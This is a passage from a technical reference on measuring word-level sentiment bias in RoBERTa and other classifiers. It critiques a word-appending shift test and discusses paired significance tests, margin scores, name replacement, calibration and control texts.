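The printed figure of 23.17% can't be right, because 92 out of 400 words is 23.0% and 93 is 23.25%. It would fit 92 out of 397 words, so three words may have dropped out of the calculation (this reference's own arithmetic).

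The more serious issue is that Garg and colleagues give no minimum size for a shift, whereas the association test has a threshold multiplier. Any net change therefore counts as bias, even a change of one review out of 4,000. This is why 88% of the words count as biased in RoBERTa-base and about 86% in RoBERTa-large.

This rule would usually count a word as biased even if it had no real lean. Suppose such a word changes the labels of 40 reviews, each with an equal chance of going either way. The changes split 20 to 20 only one time in eight, so the word counts as biased seven times in eight. McNemar's test is a simple remedy. It treats each change as a coin toss and calculates how likely chance is to produce a split at least that uneven. With 40 changes, a single word needs a split of at least 27 to 13 to be significant at the 5% level, or at least 33 to 7 with the Bonferroni correction for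 400 words (this reference's own calculations).

When the rule labels nearly every word, models will often agree by chance, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Across the two pretrained models and their further-trained versions, 70.6% of the words that were positive for any model were positive for at least two. If each of the four models had picked its positive words independently, in the numbers reported for five copies, we would expect about 76%. For negative words, the reported overlap is 56.8%, and we would expect about 44% (both expected figures are this reference's own calculations). So the models seem to agree about negative words, but there is no sign in these figures that they agree about positive ones. Many of the positive labels could come from a general effect of adding text, which needs a separate control.

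### Flips and scores

A label changes only if the review was close to the boundary. To see why, define the margin of a review $r$ as

$$M(r) = \log p(\text{great} \mid r) - \log p(\text{terrible} \mid r)$$

The label is positive when $M$ is above zero. Suppose five copies of a word lower $M$ by 1. In a review where "great" was 20 times as probable as "terrible", it is now 7.4 times as probable, and the label stays positive. In a review where it was only twice as probable, it is now 0.74 times as probable, and the label flips. The word lowered $M$ by the same amount in both reviews, but a count of flipped labels includes only the second.

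The number of flips therefore depends on how many reviews have a small margin. If 100 reviews have a margin between 0 and 1, this word flips 100 labels. If a more confident model has only ten such reviews, the same word flips ten. A difference in flips between RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large may reflect the models' confidence more than their treatment of the word.

The mean change in the margin doesn't have this problem, and the probabilities are available anyway:

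$$\bar{\delta}_w = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r} \big( M(r + K \text{ copies of } w) - M(r) \big)$$

Here $R$ is the number of reviews. This score uses every review and can detect a small lean with far fewer reviews than counting flips requires. However, a large change in a very confident verdict may have no practical consequence. If a dashboard displays only the share of positive reviews, users will notice only flips. Researchers looking for leans should use the score, and those estimating damage to a particular classifier should also count flips.

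### Replacing names

Researchers who study bias about people usually replace a word instead of adding one. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) is the example to follow. Its premise is that a classifier should give "I hate Katy Perry" and "I hate Rihanna" the same score. On a scale from −1 to +1, the study's sentiment model scored the first −0.10 and the second −0.60.

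They took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which they replaced with the names of controversial people. They then ran the sentiment model and a second model that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. If $f(x)$ is the score of the original comment and $f(x_n)$ its score with the name $n$, their three main measures are:

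- **Score sensitivity** of a name: the mean of $f(x_n) - f(x)$ over all comments.
- **Score deviation**: the standard deviation of $f(x_n)$ over all names, calculated for each comment and then averaged.
- **Label distance**: the disagreement between the set of comments that the model flags before the replacement and the set it flags afterwards, averaged over names.

Score sensitivity gives the direction of a bias for one name, and the shift test is a crude version of it. If $f$ is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, score sensitivity is the change in the share of reviews labeled positive. When the classes are the same size, this change is half of Neg_Diff − Pos_Diff (this reference's own derivation). Score deviation describes the whole model and has no direction.

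Label distance uses the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of comments in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In the invented example above, the model called 110 reviews positive before and 100 afterwards, with 97 in both groups and 113 in at least one. The label distance is therefore 1 − 97/113, or 0.14. Label distance is useful alongside net flips because ten flips in each direction would give a net change of zero but a label distance clearly above zero.

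Score deviation was between 0.070 and 0.083 for the sentiment model and between 0.022 and 0.025 for the toxicity model, depending on the source of the comments. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model is much more sensitive to names. But the sentiment scale is twice as long, and after correcting for scale length, the sentiment model's deviation is only about 1.6 times as large (this reference's own calculation). The average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring name for the same comment was 0.36 to 0.42 on the sentiment scale, about a fifth of the full range.

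In Reddit comments, some names raised the average toxicity score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the cut-off for calling a comment toxic. Even small changes in score can change many labels when enough comments lie near the cut-off. Names also affected comments with low toxicity scores more than those with high scores.

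Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that names carry meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different scores. The shift test has the same difficulty with "deadly". No formula can distinguish a bias from a correct reading, so in both cases researchers have to choose the test materials carefully.

### Inserting one common word

Adding a single word can change a prediction, even if the word means almost nothing. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain*, studied a classifier that detects aggression in tweets by young people in Chicago with links to gangs. The classifier often relied on words such as "a" and "on". To confirm this, the researchers inserted one of these words into each tweet.

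The researchers used a language model trained on about a million similar tweets to choose where to insert the word. A ten-word tweet has eleven places for a new word. The model scored every version, and the researchers kept the one it rated most natural. They then took the 800 tweets in which the insertion was least disruptive and counted how many changed from non-aggressive to aggressive.

| Classifier | "a" | "on" |
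|---|---|---|
| Older classifier from 2016 | 44 | 121 |
| Neural network from 2018 | 27 | 36 |
| New network trained with experts' highlights | 14 | 23 |

The figures are averages over several training runs, rounded to whole tweets. Experts had highlighted the words that made a tweet aggressive, and training rewarded the new network for attending to those words. Its overall F1 score was 69.8, compared with 69.4 for the 2018 network. Two classifiers with nearly the same F1 score can therefore differ considerably in how sensitive they are to irrelevant words.

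Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the altered tweets looked real, a check that text repeating "plight" five times would fail. They gave experts 18 altered and 18 original tweets. The experts identified 25 of the 36 correctly, compared with the 18 expected from guessing, and called three tweets in each group nonsensical.

Their count includes only changes to "aggressive". An unstable classifier might change just as many tweets in the other direction, and the count can't distinguish this from a real lean towards "aggressive", whereas the shift test's net flips can. This matters less for the study's purpose, since a false accusation is the more harmful error.

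*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) used a simpler method and inserted words at random positions. It measured the mean change in a BERT classifier's probability of "toxic" across 10,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments. Terms for social identities raised the probability by 6 percentage points on average, and ten words that had strongly influenced the classifier's earlier predictions raised it by 41 points. Random insertion often makes a sentence ungrammatical, but many of the comments already were.

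Ebert and colleagues then did the reverse and masked the same ten words wherever they occurred in toxic comments, which lowered the probability by 34 points on average. Masking is a valuable check for the shift test too. If "cheese" makes RoBERTa more negative, masking the word in restaurant reviews that already contain it should make the model's predictions more positive. The surrounding text is natural, and the word appears only once. The check fails for words such as "conjecture", which reviewers hardly ever use.

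### Adding a term for a group

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) applied score sensitivity to terms for disability in *Automated Ableism*. They wrote ten sentence templates, such as "I have a ... friend", and filled the gap with clinical terms ("hearing loss"), everyday terms ("deaf", "blind"), terms for people without disabilities ("neurotypical") or common adjectives ("good", "new", "big"). Some templates also contain emotion words, and the combinations gave 1,920 sentences, including versions with no term. The table shows the mean change in score from the versions with no term for the four sentiment tools they tested.

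| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Terms for people without disabilities | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The VADER tool adds up the scores of single words from the lexicon of the same name, so the words in terms such as "hearing loss" and "depression" probably lower the total. The output of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, changes with both kinds of disability term.

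Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are biased against people with disabilities, but this table is poor evidence of bias in Google's service. The clinical terms lowered its score by 0.04, a statistically significant difference from sentences with no term, but "good", "new" and similar adjectives lowered it by 0.05. Adding almost any word seems to lower its score slightly. About 0.05 of DistilBERT's drop also occurs with words unrelated to disability. The shift test compares a sentence only with its shorter original, so it mixes the effect of the particular word with the effect of adding any word.

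The researchers also replaced "disability" and "disabled" in real posts from Reddit and Twitter with the same groups of terms. DistilBERT's mean score was −0.44 with clinical terms and −0.12 with terms for people without disabilities. Since both groups of terms appear in the same place in the same posts, the gap between the two scores is better evidence of bias than either score alone.

### Politicians' names in news sentences

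Replacement also works on a much larger scale. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European newspapers, each in six languages. They asked seven large language models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the person named, and got nearly 25 million answers.

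Most of the preparation went into finding sentences that make sense with any name. For example, the researchers rejected a sentence that called Christine Lagarde the director of the IMF, because the title is false for everyone else. They also wrote a male and a female version of each sentence. Some odd cases remained. One accepted sentence is about someone who wanted Mussolini and Hitler to develop closer ties, and replacing Mussolini with Jacinda Ardern, who is also on the list, changes the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

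To measure how much the answers depend on the name, they calculated the entropy of the labels for each sentence and averaged it over the sentences:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of names that receive label $k$. If all the names get the same label, the entropy is zero. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.47 if one name in ten gets a different label and 1 if the names split evenly between two labels (this reference's calculation). Like score deviation, entropy measures a model's inconsistency but not whom it favors, so the study also compared average sentiment between groups of politicians.

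The models were more positive about left-wing and centrist politicians than about right-wing and far-right ones. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and larger models had stronger biases than smaller ones in the same family. Average scores were 0.23 below neutral for Donald Trump, 0.28 for Marine Le Pen and 0.81 for Adolf Hitler, though few readers would object to the bias against Hitler.

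The best part of Elbouanani and colleagues' design is its control, an invented name for each politician that fitted the same gender, birth year and country. With these names, most of the political differences disappeared, which is strong evidence that the models were reacting to what they had learned about the politicians. Female names still scored slightly higher than male ones, and Russian and other non-Western names scored somewhat lower.

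The successor study uses scores instead of labels. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, collected 1.9 billion data points on politicians, countries and companies. They gave each possible label a weight and averaged the weights using the model's probabilities, which yields a continuous score $s$. They then standardized it within each sentence:

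$$\delta = \frac{s - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ cover all the names in that sentence. In the shift test, $s$ could be the share of "great" in the combined probability of "great" and "terrible", with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ calculated over all 400 words after the same review. Subtracting $\mu$ removes any effect that all the additions share, but also any bias shared by most of the words, as normalization does in the association test. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives every review the same influence, even one on which the words make almost no difference.

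The 2026 study also compared bias scores from artificial and real text. GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task. For Llama-3-70B, the scores from these sentences had correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 with those from real news, tweets and financial text. Artificial sentences can therefore replace real ones, at least when they are fluent. It is not known whether this also holds for a review with five loose words at the end.

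### Which change to make

The three methods have different strengths:

| | Appending copies | Inserting one word | Replacing a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable words | Any | Words that fit somewhere in the text | Words of the same kind |
| Fluency | Very poor | Fair, if a language model picks the place | Good, after screening |
| Original text | Complete | Complete | Loses one word |
| Length | Grows with $K$ | Grows slightly | Stays almost the same |
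| Natural comparison | The same review without the word | The same review without the word | Other words in the same place |

Appending is popular because it treats all 400 neutral words alike and leaves the review intact, so one program can test the whole list overnight. The words include nouns, verbs, adjectives and names, and no sentence has a gap that fits them all. Replacement therefore works only within a group, such as foods or months, but its results there are more convincing.

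Even fluent test sentences should be varied, because one wording can miss a bias that another reveals. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had language models write sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, and ran them on 14 sentiment classifiers. A test case failed if a classifier gave the sentences different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart. A sentence about someone who "immersed himself" or "herself" in coding revealed no bias, but a rearranged version did. On average, about 118 of the original test cases failed per classifier, and rewording or restructuring the sentences exposed about 58 more failures. Producing natural sentences also takes work. The researchers discarded 2,248 cases, including one that mentioned a Muslim "Friday school", which the language model had invented as a counterpart to Sunday school.

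Replacement can also test cases where the predicted sentiment should stay the same. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) includes a check that swaps words such as "the" and "of" for alternatives suggested by BERT. A classifier that often fails this check will produce many flips in any of the tests above, whichever word is being tested.

For a list like that of Garg and colleagues, it makes sense to append first and replace afterwards. Appending each of the 400 words lets us rank them by the mean change in the margin. We can then test the words at both ends of the ranking by comparing them with words of the same kind in real sentences. To test "cheese", for example, we can take restaurant reviews that mention bread in passing, such as "we ordered some bread while we waited", and replace "bread" with "cheese", "rice" and "soup". If "cheese" gets lower scores than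 the other three across many such reviews, RoBERTa's bias affects text that customers might write. If it doesn't, the earlier result probably came from the repetition.

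## Separate a word's effect from the effect of adding text

With five copies of each word, the shift test classed 57% of the neutral words as positive for RoBERTa-base and 63.2% for RoBERTa-large. This may be because adding almost any text to the end of a review makes "great" slightly more probable compared with "terrible". Most neutral words could also really have a positive bias in RoBERTa, but the first explanation is simpler.

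This general effect is the baseline shift: the change in labels caused by appending any text at all, whatever the word means. With the margin $M$ from the previous section, the change in a review $r$ has two parts:

$$M(r + K \text{ copies of } w) - M(r) = B_K(r) + \delta_{w,K}(r)$$

$B_K$ is the baseline shift for $K$ copies, and $\delta_{w,K}$ is the effect of the word itself. If the baseline shift is +0.3 and the word's own effect is −0.2, the sum is +0.1, so a word with a negative bias looks positive. Garg and colleagues measured only the sum. Separating the two parts requires appending other text and measuring the shift it causes.

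### How a tilt can cause a baseline shift

A classifier has a tilt if it favours one label regardless of the review. The simplest way to measure it is to leave the review out. In *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023) gave BERT-base only a mask token and compared the probabilities of "good" and "bad". "Good" got 0.92 and "bad" got 0.08, a log-odds margin of about 2.4.

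Appended text puts more distance between the review and the blank, and it may weaken the review's influence on the prediction. Suppose that it moves every margin a tenth of the way towards the margin for an empty input, $m_0$:

$$M' = 0.9\,M + 0.1\,m_0$$

With $m_0 = 2.4$, a mildly negative review with a margin of −0.2 moves to +0.06, so its label flips to positive. No review can flip to negative, because $M'$ is above zero whenever $M$ is. Adding meaningless text would therefore produce only positive flips (this reference's own calculation).

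The one-tenth figure is invented, and results for RoBERTa may not hold for BERT. RoBERTa does seem to favour one label even without a review, though. Nie and colleagues raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 66.1% to 79.5% just by correcting for the model's answer to an empty input. They don't report which label it favoured, but running the model once on "It was [MASK]." without a review would show whether it favours "great" or "terrible".

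### Tilt depends on the model and the language

A tilt can also appear only on real reviews. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, a June 2026 study by Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, tested four models on 250 positive and 250 negative product reviews in each of two languages. The table gives accuracy on positive reviews, then on negative ones.

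| Model | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa-v3 | 92.0% / 92.4% | 92.4% / 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% / 99.2% | 95.2% / 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% / 99.2% | 94.4% / 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.4% / 99.2% | 95.6% / 96.8% |

The three large language models leaned negative in French, while their gaps in Japanese were too small to be statistically significant. mDeBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, leaned positive in Japanese and had almost no gap in French. It labelled 270 of the 500 Japanese reviews as positive, while GPT-5.4 labelled only 231 of the 500 French ones as positive (calculated for this report from the error counts). Here mDeBERTa classified each review by whether it implied "The sentiment is positive" or "The sentiment is negative", rather than by filling in a blank.

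These tilts seem to come partly from how people write. Of the 39 negative Japanese reviews that mDeBERTa misclassified, 97% were indirect or began with something positive, such as praise for the design. Between 67% and 79% of the positive French reviews that the large language models misclassified contained words such as "mais" ("but") or "problème". An empty prompt wouldn't reveal this kind of tilt, so a study should also report the classifier's accuracy on the study's own positive and negative reviews.

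In the shift test, a tilt may determine the direction of the baseline shift. It also changes how many reviews are close enough to the boundary to flip in each direction.

### Correcting the tilt

The usual correction is contextual calibration, from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). The method feeds the model a content-free input, such as "N/A", and adjusts the label probabilities so that this input comes out even. In one example, the model had rated "N/A" as 61.8% positive. To avoid relying on a single string, the method averages the results for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty input. As *RBCorr* (2026) explains, the correction amounts to dividing each label's probability by its average probability for the content-free inputs. With two label words, this subtracts the content-free margin:

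$$M_{\text{calibrated}}(r) = M(r) - m_0$$

So calibration only moves the cut-off between the labels from 0 to $m_0$. For BERT-base, this shift was too small. The best cut-off on Amazon reviews was a probability of 0.96 for "good", higher than the 0.92 obtained with the mask token. Calibration raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.7%, while a method that used the average output over all the test reviews reached 71.3%.

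Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, also used unlabelled reviews. They weighted the label words so that the average predicted probability of each class matched its expected share, which is one half for balanced data. They tried this on FlanT5, a model trained to follow instructions, with six prompts and 25 pairs of label words. The table shows the mean accuracy over all combinations.

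| Reviews | Uncorrected | Empty input | Unlabelled reviews | Best possible cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Amazon | 86.0% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 96.1% |

The results in the last column required the true labels, and the unlabelled method came within half a point of them. A shift test with 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews can similarly set the cut-off so that the model labels half of the original reviews as positive. Equal numbers of reviews can then flip in each direction.

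Correcting the output doesn't always help. He, Long and Roy (2024) tested the correction on RoBERTa-large with eight classification datasets in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*. It raised the average score from 44.3 to 51.1 when the model had no further training, but lowered it from 77.1 to 74.8 after the model had been fine-tuned with prompts on a few examples. Two of the four models in the 2022 experiments had extra training of this kind, so their corrected cut-offs need checking against labelled reviews.

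Even a perfect cut-off doesn't remove the baseline shift. The mean change in the margin stays the same, because $m_0$ is subtracted both before and after the word is added. The number of flips changes, but it still includes flips that any added text would cause.

### Meaningless text can have a sentiment

A control text should have no sentiment of its own, but He et al. point out that a text without information doesn't necessarily have neutral sentiment. They had GPT-4 write about 1,000 "null" inputs, including "A message without purpose," which would be negative as a review.

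Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found a similar problem with "N/A". When they used it to calibrate GPT-J, a left-to-right model, on three sets of reviews, the calibrated model gave too many positive labels. Longer strings of "N/A" made this worse, but the same number of random English words didn't cause the problem. Since calibration divides by the model's output for "N/A", the string must have leaned negative, and more strongly when repeated (this reference's inference). This is close to a baseline shift in the shift test, though in the opposite direction from the one suspected in RoBERTa.

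Two other findings from that study are useful for designing controls. Longer reviews needed longer random texts for calibration, and 20 random texts were enough for a stable average.

The source of the random words can matter too. On a hate speech detection dataset of tweets, random words from the tweets made GPT-J predict "hate" with a probability of 0.95, whereas random English words produced no clear preference. On film reviews, random words from the reviews had no such effect. General English words are still a safer control, because words from one-sided reviews could carry the reviews' sentiment.

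*Batch Calibration* (2023) describes another failure, mainly in tasks that compare two texts. If both texts are "N/A", the model may predict that one follows from the other because they are identical. This problem doesn't arise when the input is a single review.

### Repeated words behave differently from random ones

Random words match the added text in length but not in repetition. Models that write from left to right process random and repeated words differently. Many of them give a large share of their attention (the weight each token has in a calculation) to the first token of the input. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this also happens when the text is random tokens, but not in Mistral and LLaMA models when the whole text is one repeated token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated tokens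 activate the neurons that normally mark the start of the text.

These results may not apply to RoBERTa, which reads in both directions and has a separate learned vector for each position. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) provides more relevant evidence because its 13 main models included two masked ones, ModernBERT-base and ModernBERT-large. Wang repeated a noun between one and 30 times and measured its probability in a blank. When the blank came directly after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When the blank was in a new sentence (such as "The word I keep thinking about is [MASK]."), the probability typically rose to an early peak and then fell. For ModernBERT-base, it was 0.67 with three copies and 0.37 with 30.

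The shift test resembles the second case because "It was [MASK]" starts a new sentence after the copies, so extra copies may have less effect. Wang also found that using ten times as many copies in ModernBERT-large raised their total share of the blank's attention only from 0.09 to 0.14.

Wang used controls to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of meaning. In the four models that Wang examined more closely, the tested noun had a probability of about 0.001 or less after adding 30 copies of "table", 30 random nouns or no words. In ModernBERT-large, adding 30 different words related to the noun raised the total probability of its synonyms to 0.316. Repeating the noun itself raised that total to only 0.027 with three copies and 0.015 with 30.

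This could be a weakness of the shift test, which relies on the meaning of "plight" to make a different word, "terrible", more probable. Repeating "plight" seems to be a poor way to do that. But Wang did not measure sentiment or the effect of a preceding review, so the result is a reason to test small values of $K$, including 1, but does not prove that 15 copies are too many.

### Choosing controls

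Each control removes a different part of the baseline shift:

| Added text | What it accounts for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A repeated function word, such as "the" | Length and repetition | The word may have a small lean of its own |
| Different random tokens | Length | No repetition |
| One random token, repeated | Length and repetition | Some draws have a clear sentiment |
| The average neutral word | Everything the tested words share | Also removes a bias they share |

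Function words are a natural first choice. The checks in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* treat "the", "and", "of" and "to" as irrelevant to sentiment. But "the the the the the" looks like a typing error, which may suggest a careless or angry writer, so it is safer to test several function words and look at each result.

When the control uses random tokens, it makes sense to draw whole words rather than fragments and to average over at least 20 draws. Any control also needs the same number of tokens as the copies it is compared with.

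Subtracting the average effect of the neutral words requires no additional runs, because the study has already tested all 400 words. However, it forces the average effect to zero, a limitation it shares with normalizing the association test over the tested words. It can show that "tax" is more negative than most neutral words, but not whether neutral words in general have a positive bias. Function words and random tokens can help answer the second question.

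### A worked example

Suppose that a researcher adds five tokens to each of 4,000 reviews and counts the flips (the numbers are invented):

| Added text | Flips to positive | Flips to negative | Net flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", five times | 115 | 65 | +50 |
| "of", five times | 130 | 66 | +64 |
| Random tokens, average of 20 draws | 120 | 69 | +51 |
| Average neutral word | 125 | 70 | +55 |
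| "bucket", five times | 130 | 72 | +58 |
| "tax", five times | 85 | 100 | −15 |

The four controls average +55 net flips. Subtracting this leaves +3 for "bucket", which is neutral, and −70 for "tax", which is clearly negative. Without the controls, "bucket" would look clearly positive and "tax" almost neutral.

The four controls range from +50 to +64, so a corrected result of +3 is too small to attribute to the word. If the controls varied much more, say from −20 to +90, there would be no single baseline shift to subtract, and the researcher would have to find out why they varied so much.

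Subtracting the same number from every word's score doesn't change the words' ranking, but it moves the zero point, which can change the percentage of words that count as positive or negative. The 2022 rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the finding that 57% or 63.2% of the neutral words are positive.

The same correction works for the margin. For each review, one subtracts the average margin with the control texts from the margin with the word, then averages the differences over all reviews. The margin is usually a better measure than flips, with or without the correction.

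### A paired test for flips

McNemar's test, from the previous section, checks whether chance could explain a word's net flips. With $b$ flips to positive and $c$ flips to negative, its usual formula is

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

The sum of $b + c$ coin tosses that each add or subtract 1 has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b + c}$, so $z$ is the net number of flips measured in standard deviations. If only one word is tested, its effect is significant at the 5% level when $z$ is about 2 or more in either direction. With the Bonferroni correction for 400 words, the threshold rises to 3.84.

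| Flips to positive | Flips to negative | $z$ | One word | 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2 | Borderline | Not significant |
| 70 | 30 | 4 | Significant | Significant |

The formula approximates the p-value. For the 60 to 40 split, it gives 4.6%, but an exact binomial test, which treats each flip as a fair coin toss, gives 5.7%. The exact test is better for borderline cases and for words with few flips. The p-values and the table are this reference's own calculations.

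The test is called paired because it compares two labels for the same review. An unpaired comparison of percentages would miss most effects of this size. Suppose the model labels 2,000 of 4,000 reviews as positive before the word is added and 2,040 after, with 70 reviews flipping to positive and 30 to negative. The paired test gives $z = 4$, but treating the labels as two separate samples of 4,000 reviews gives only $z = 0.9$ (this reference's own calculation). Rajiv and colleagues were right to use an unpaired test, since their positive and negative reviews were different texts.

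A significant result doesn't rule out a baseline shift. In the worked example, "bucket" has a $z$ of 4.1 and passes the test even with the correction for 400 words, but so does "of", with a $z$ of 4.6. Comparing the word with a control instead of the unaltered review solves this problem. Then $b$ is the number of reviews that are positive with the word but negative with the control, and $c$ is the reverse.

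For "tax" and "the", the net difference is −15 − 50 = −65. If 30 reviews are positive only with "tax" and 95 only with "the", $z$ is −5.8. For "bucket" and "the", the net difference is +8. If the corresponding counts are 44 and 36, $z$ is 0.9, so there is no sign of a difference (this reference's own calculations). It is best to repeat the test with several controls and trust only the words that pass with all of them.

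### Do more copies reveal more bias?

Garg and colleagues' results don't consistently support their claim that the numbers of positive and negative words rise with the repetition count $K$, but more slowly as $K$ gets larger. The table shows the shares of neutral words classed as positive and as negative, in that order.

| Model | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ | $K = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 57% / 31% | 58% / 34% | 59.2% / 34.5% |
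| RoBERTa-large | 63.2% / 23.17% | 60.2% / 23% | 59.5% / 22% |
| RoBERTa-base, further trained | 44.5% / 17.6% | 44% / 27.5% | 45% / 30% |
| RoBERTa-large, further trained | 44.5% / 44.8% | 48.1% / 41.8% | 49.8% / 39% |

The positive and negative shares both rise at every step only for RoBERTa-base. For RoBERTa-large, both fall at every step, and their total drops from 86.4% to 81.5%. For the further-trained RoBERTa-large, the positive share rises and the negative share falls, so the total hardly changes.

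Any net change counts as bias, so these percentages measure its strength poorly. If extra copies raise a net change from 20 to 200, the percentage stays the same. A confident model may also have so few flips at $K = 5$ that many words end in a tie, and a few more flips at $K = 10$ would break those ties. This could explain the jump from 17.6% to 27.5% in the further-trained RoBERTa-base, even if the underlying bias barely changed.

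The choice of $K$ also affects which words rank as most negative or most positive. For RoBERTa-base, only four of the ten most negative words at $K = 5$ ("deadly", "judgement", "screaming" and "glare") are still in the top ten at $K = 15$. The words that drop out include "plight" and "appeal", and their replacements include "speculation" and "referee". Five of the ten most positive words remain, and the newcomers include "anyways", "utilizes" and "attaches", which don't seem especially positive. RoBERTa-large is more consistent, keeping six of the ten negative words and seven of the ten positive ones. These overlap counts are this reference's own.

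A new study could use 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15 copies of the word, with controls at each count, and plot the corrected change in the margin. A word that shifts the margin in the same direction at every count is a much better candidate for a real bias than one whose effect appears only after ten copies. A single copy is also closest to how a customer might use the word.

### The strength score

Garg and colleagues combine the results for different values of $K$ into one strength score:

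$$q = \frac{1}{n} \sum_K \frac{\text{Neg\_Diff} - \text{Pos\_Diff}}{K^2}$$

The numerator is the net change towards positive described in the previous section. Dividing by $K^2$ gives more weight to changes that need fewer copies. With 5, 10 and 15 copies, the weights are 1/25, 1/100 and 1/225, or about 73%, 18% and 8% of the total (this reference's own calculation), so the score mostly reflects the result for five copies. The paper gives no reason for dividing by $K^2$ rather than $K$.

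These are the strongest published scores for RoBERTa-base:

| Negative words | Score | Positive words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deadly" | −36.74 | "shone" | 15.52 |
| "judgement" | −30.35 | "dominant" | 12.67 |
| "screaming" | −18.26 | "clout" | 12.49 |
| "plight" | −16.29 | "intrigue" | 11.37 |

The captions attribute these scores to the further-trained model, but this must be a mistake. Words such as "plight", "clout" and "intrigue" match the published model's top ten, and the paper gives a different set of scores, also labelled as further trained, that does match the further-trained model.

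The paper doesn't state the units of the score or define $n$. If $K$ is 5, 10 and 15, the scores can't be based on accuracies in percent. Even if $n$ is 1, the score of −36.74 for "deadly" would require a difference of about 675 percentage points at each $K$, while the largest possible difference is 200. Percentages would be possible if the score also included a run with a single copy, but the paper mentions no such run. Counts of reviews would fit, with "deadly" causing a net change of about 675 of the 4,000 reviews if the change is the same at each $K$. If $n$ were 3, for the three values of $K$, the change would have to be about 2,025 reviews, or practically every review that a balanced classifier labels as positive. So the scores are probably sums over review counts, without the division by 3. All these calculations are this reference's own.

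The score also includes the baseline shift. In the worked example, the baseline is +55 net flips at each $K$. With counts of reviews and $n = 1$, this would add 3.0 to every word's score (this reference's own calculation). Subtracting it would lower "shone" from 15.5 to 12.5 and "deadly" from −36.7 to −39.7.

The published scores are consistent with a small positive baseline shift. Most are positive, but the two strongest are negative and about twice the highest positive score in magnitude. A general push towards "great" could make many weak words slightly positive without hiding the few that RoBERTa links strongly to bad reviews. This pattern doesn't prove there is a shift, because "deadly" and "screaming" are probably mislabelled as neutral and would have large negative scores anyway. Running RoBERTa-base on the same reviews with five copies of "the" would test for a shift directly.

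## Compare the two tests on the same words

Garg and colleagues ran both tests on the same 400 neutral words and reported a large overlap between the results. They concluded that the tests detect the same trend and that it is a real bias in the models. Judging this conclusion requires knowing how much the tests should agree in theory and how much they would agree by chance.

### What Bayes' rule predicts

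The two tests work in opposite directions. The association test starts from a review's sentiment and measures the probability of a word, while the shift test starts from the word and measures the probability of a sentiment. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a word $w$ in one place in a text and a label word in another,

$$\frac{p(\text{great} \mid w)}{p(\text{terrible} \mid w)} = \frac{p(\text{great})}{p(\text{terrible})} \times \frac{p(w \mid \text{great})}{p(w \mid \text{terrible})}$$

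The left side gives the odds of "great" against "terrible" once the word is in the text, which is what the shift test measures. The last fraction is roughly what the association test measures, except that the test uses good and bad reviews instead of the two label words. If "plight" is twice as probable in a text with "terrible" as in the same text with "great", adding "plight" must double the odds of "terrible". In a review with even odds, the chance of "terrible" would then rise from 50% to 67%.

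The tests would therefore have to agree on which way every word leans if two conditions held, but neither holds for RoBERTa. The first is that all the model's probabilities come from one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text. The second is that the word appears in the same position in both tests.

### RoBERTa's probabilities contradict each other

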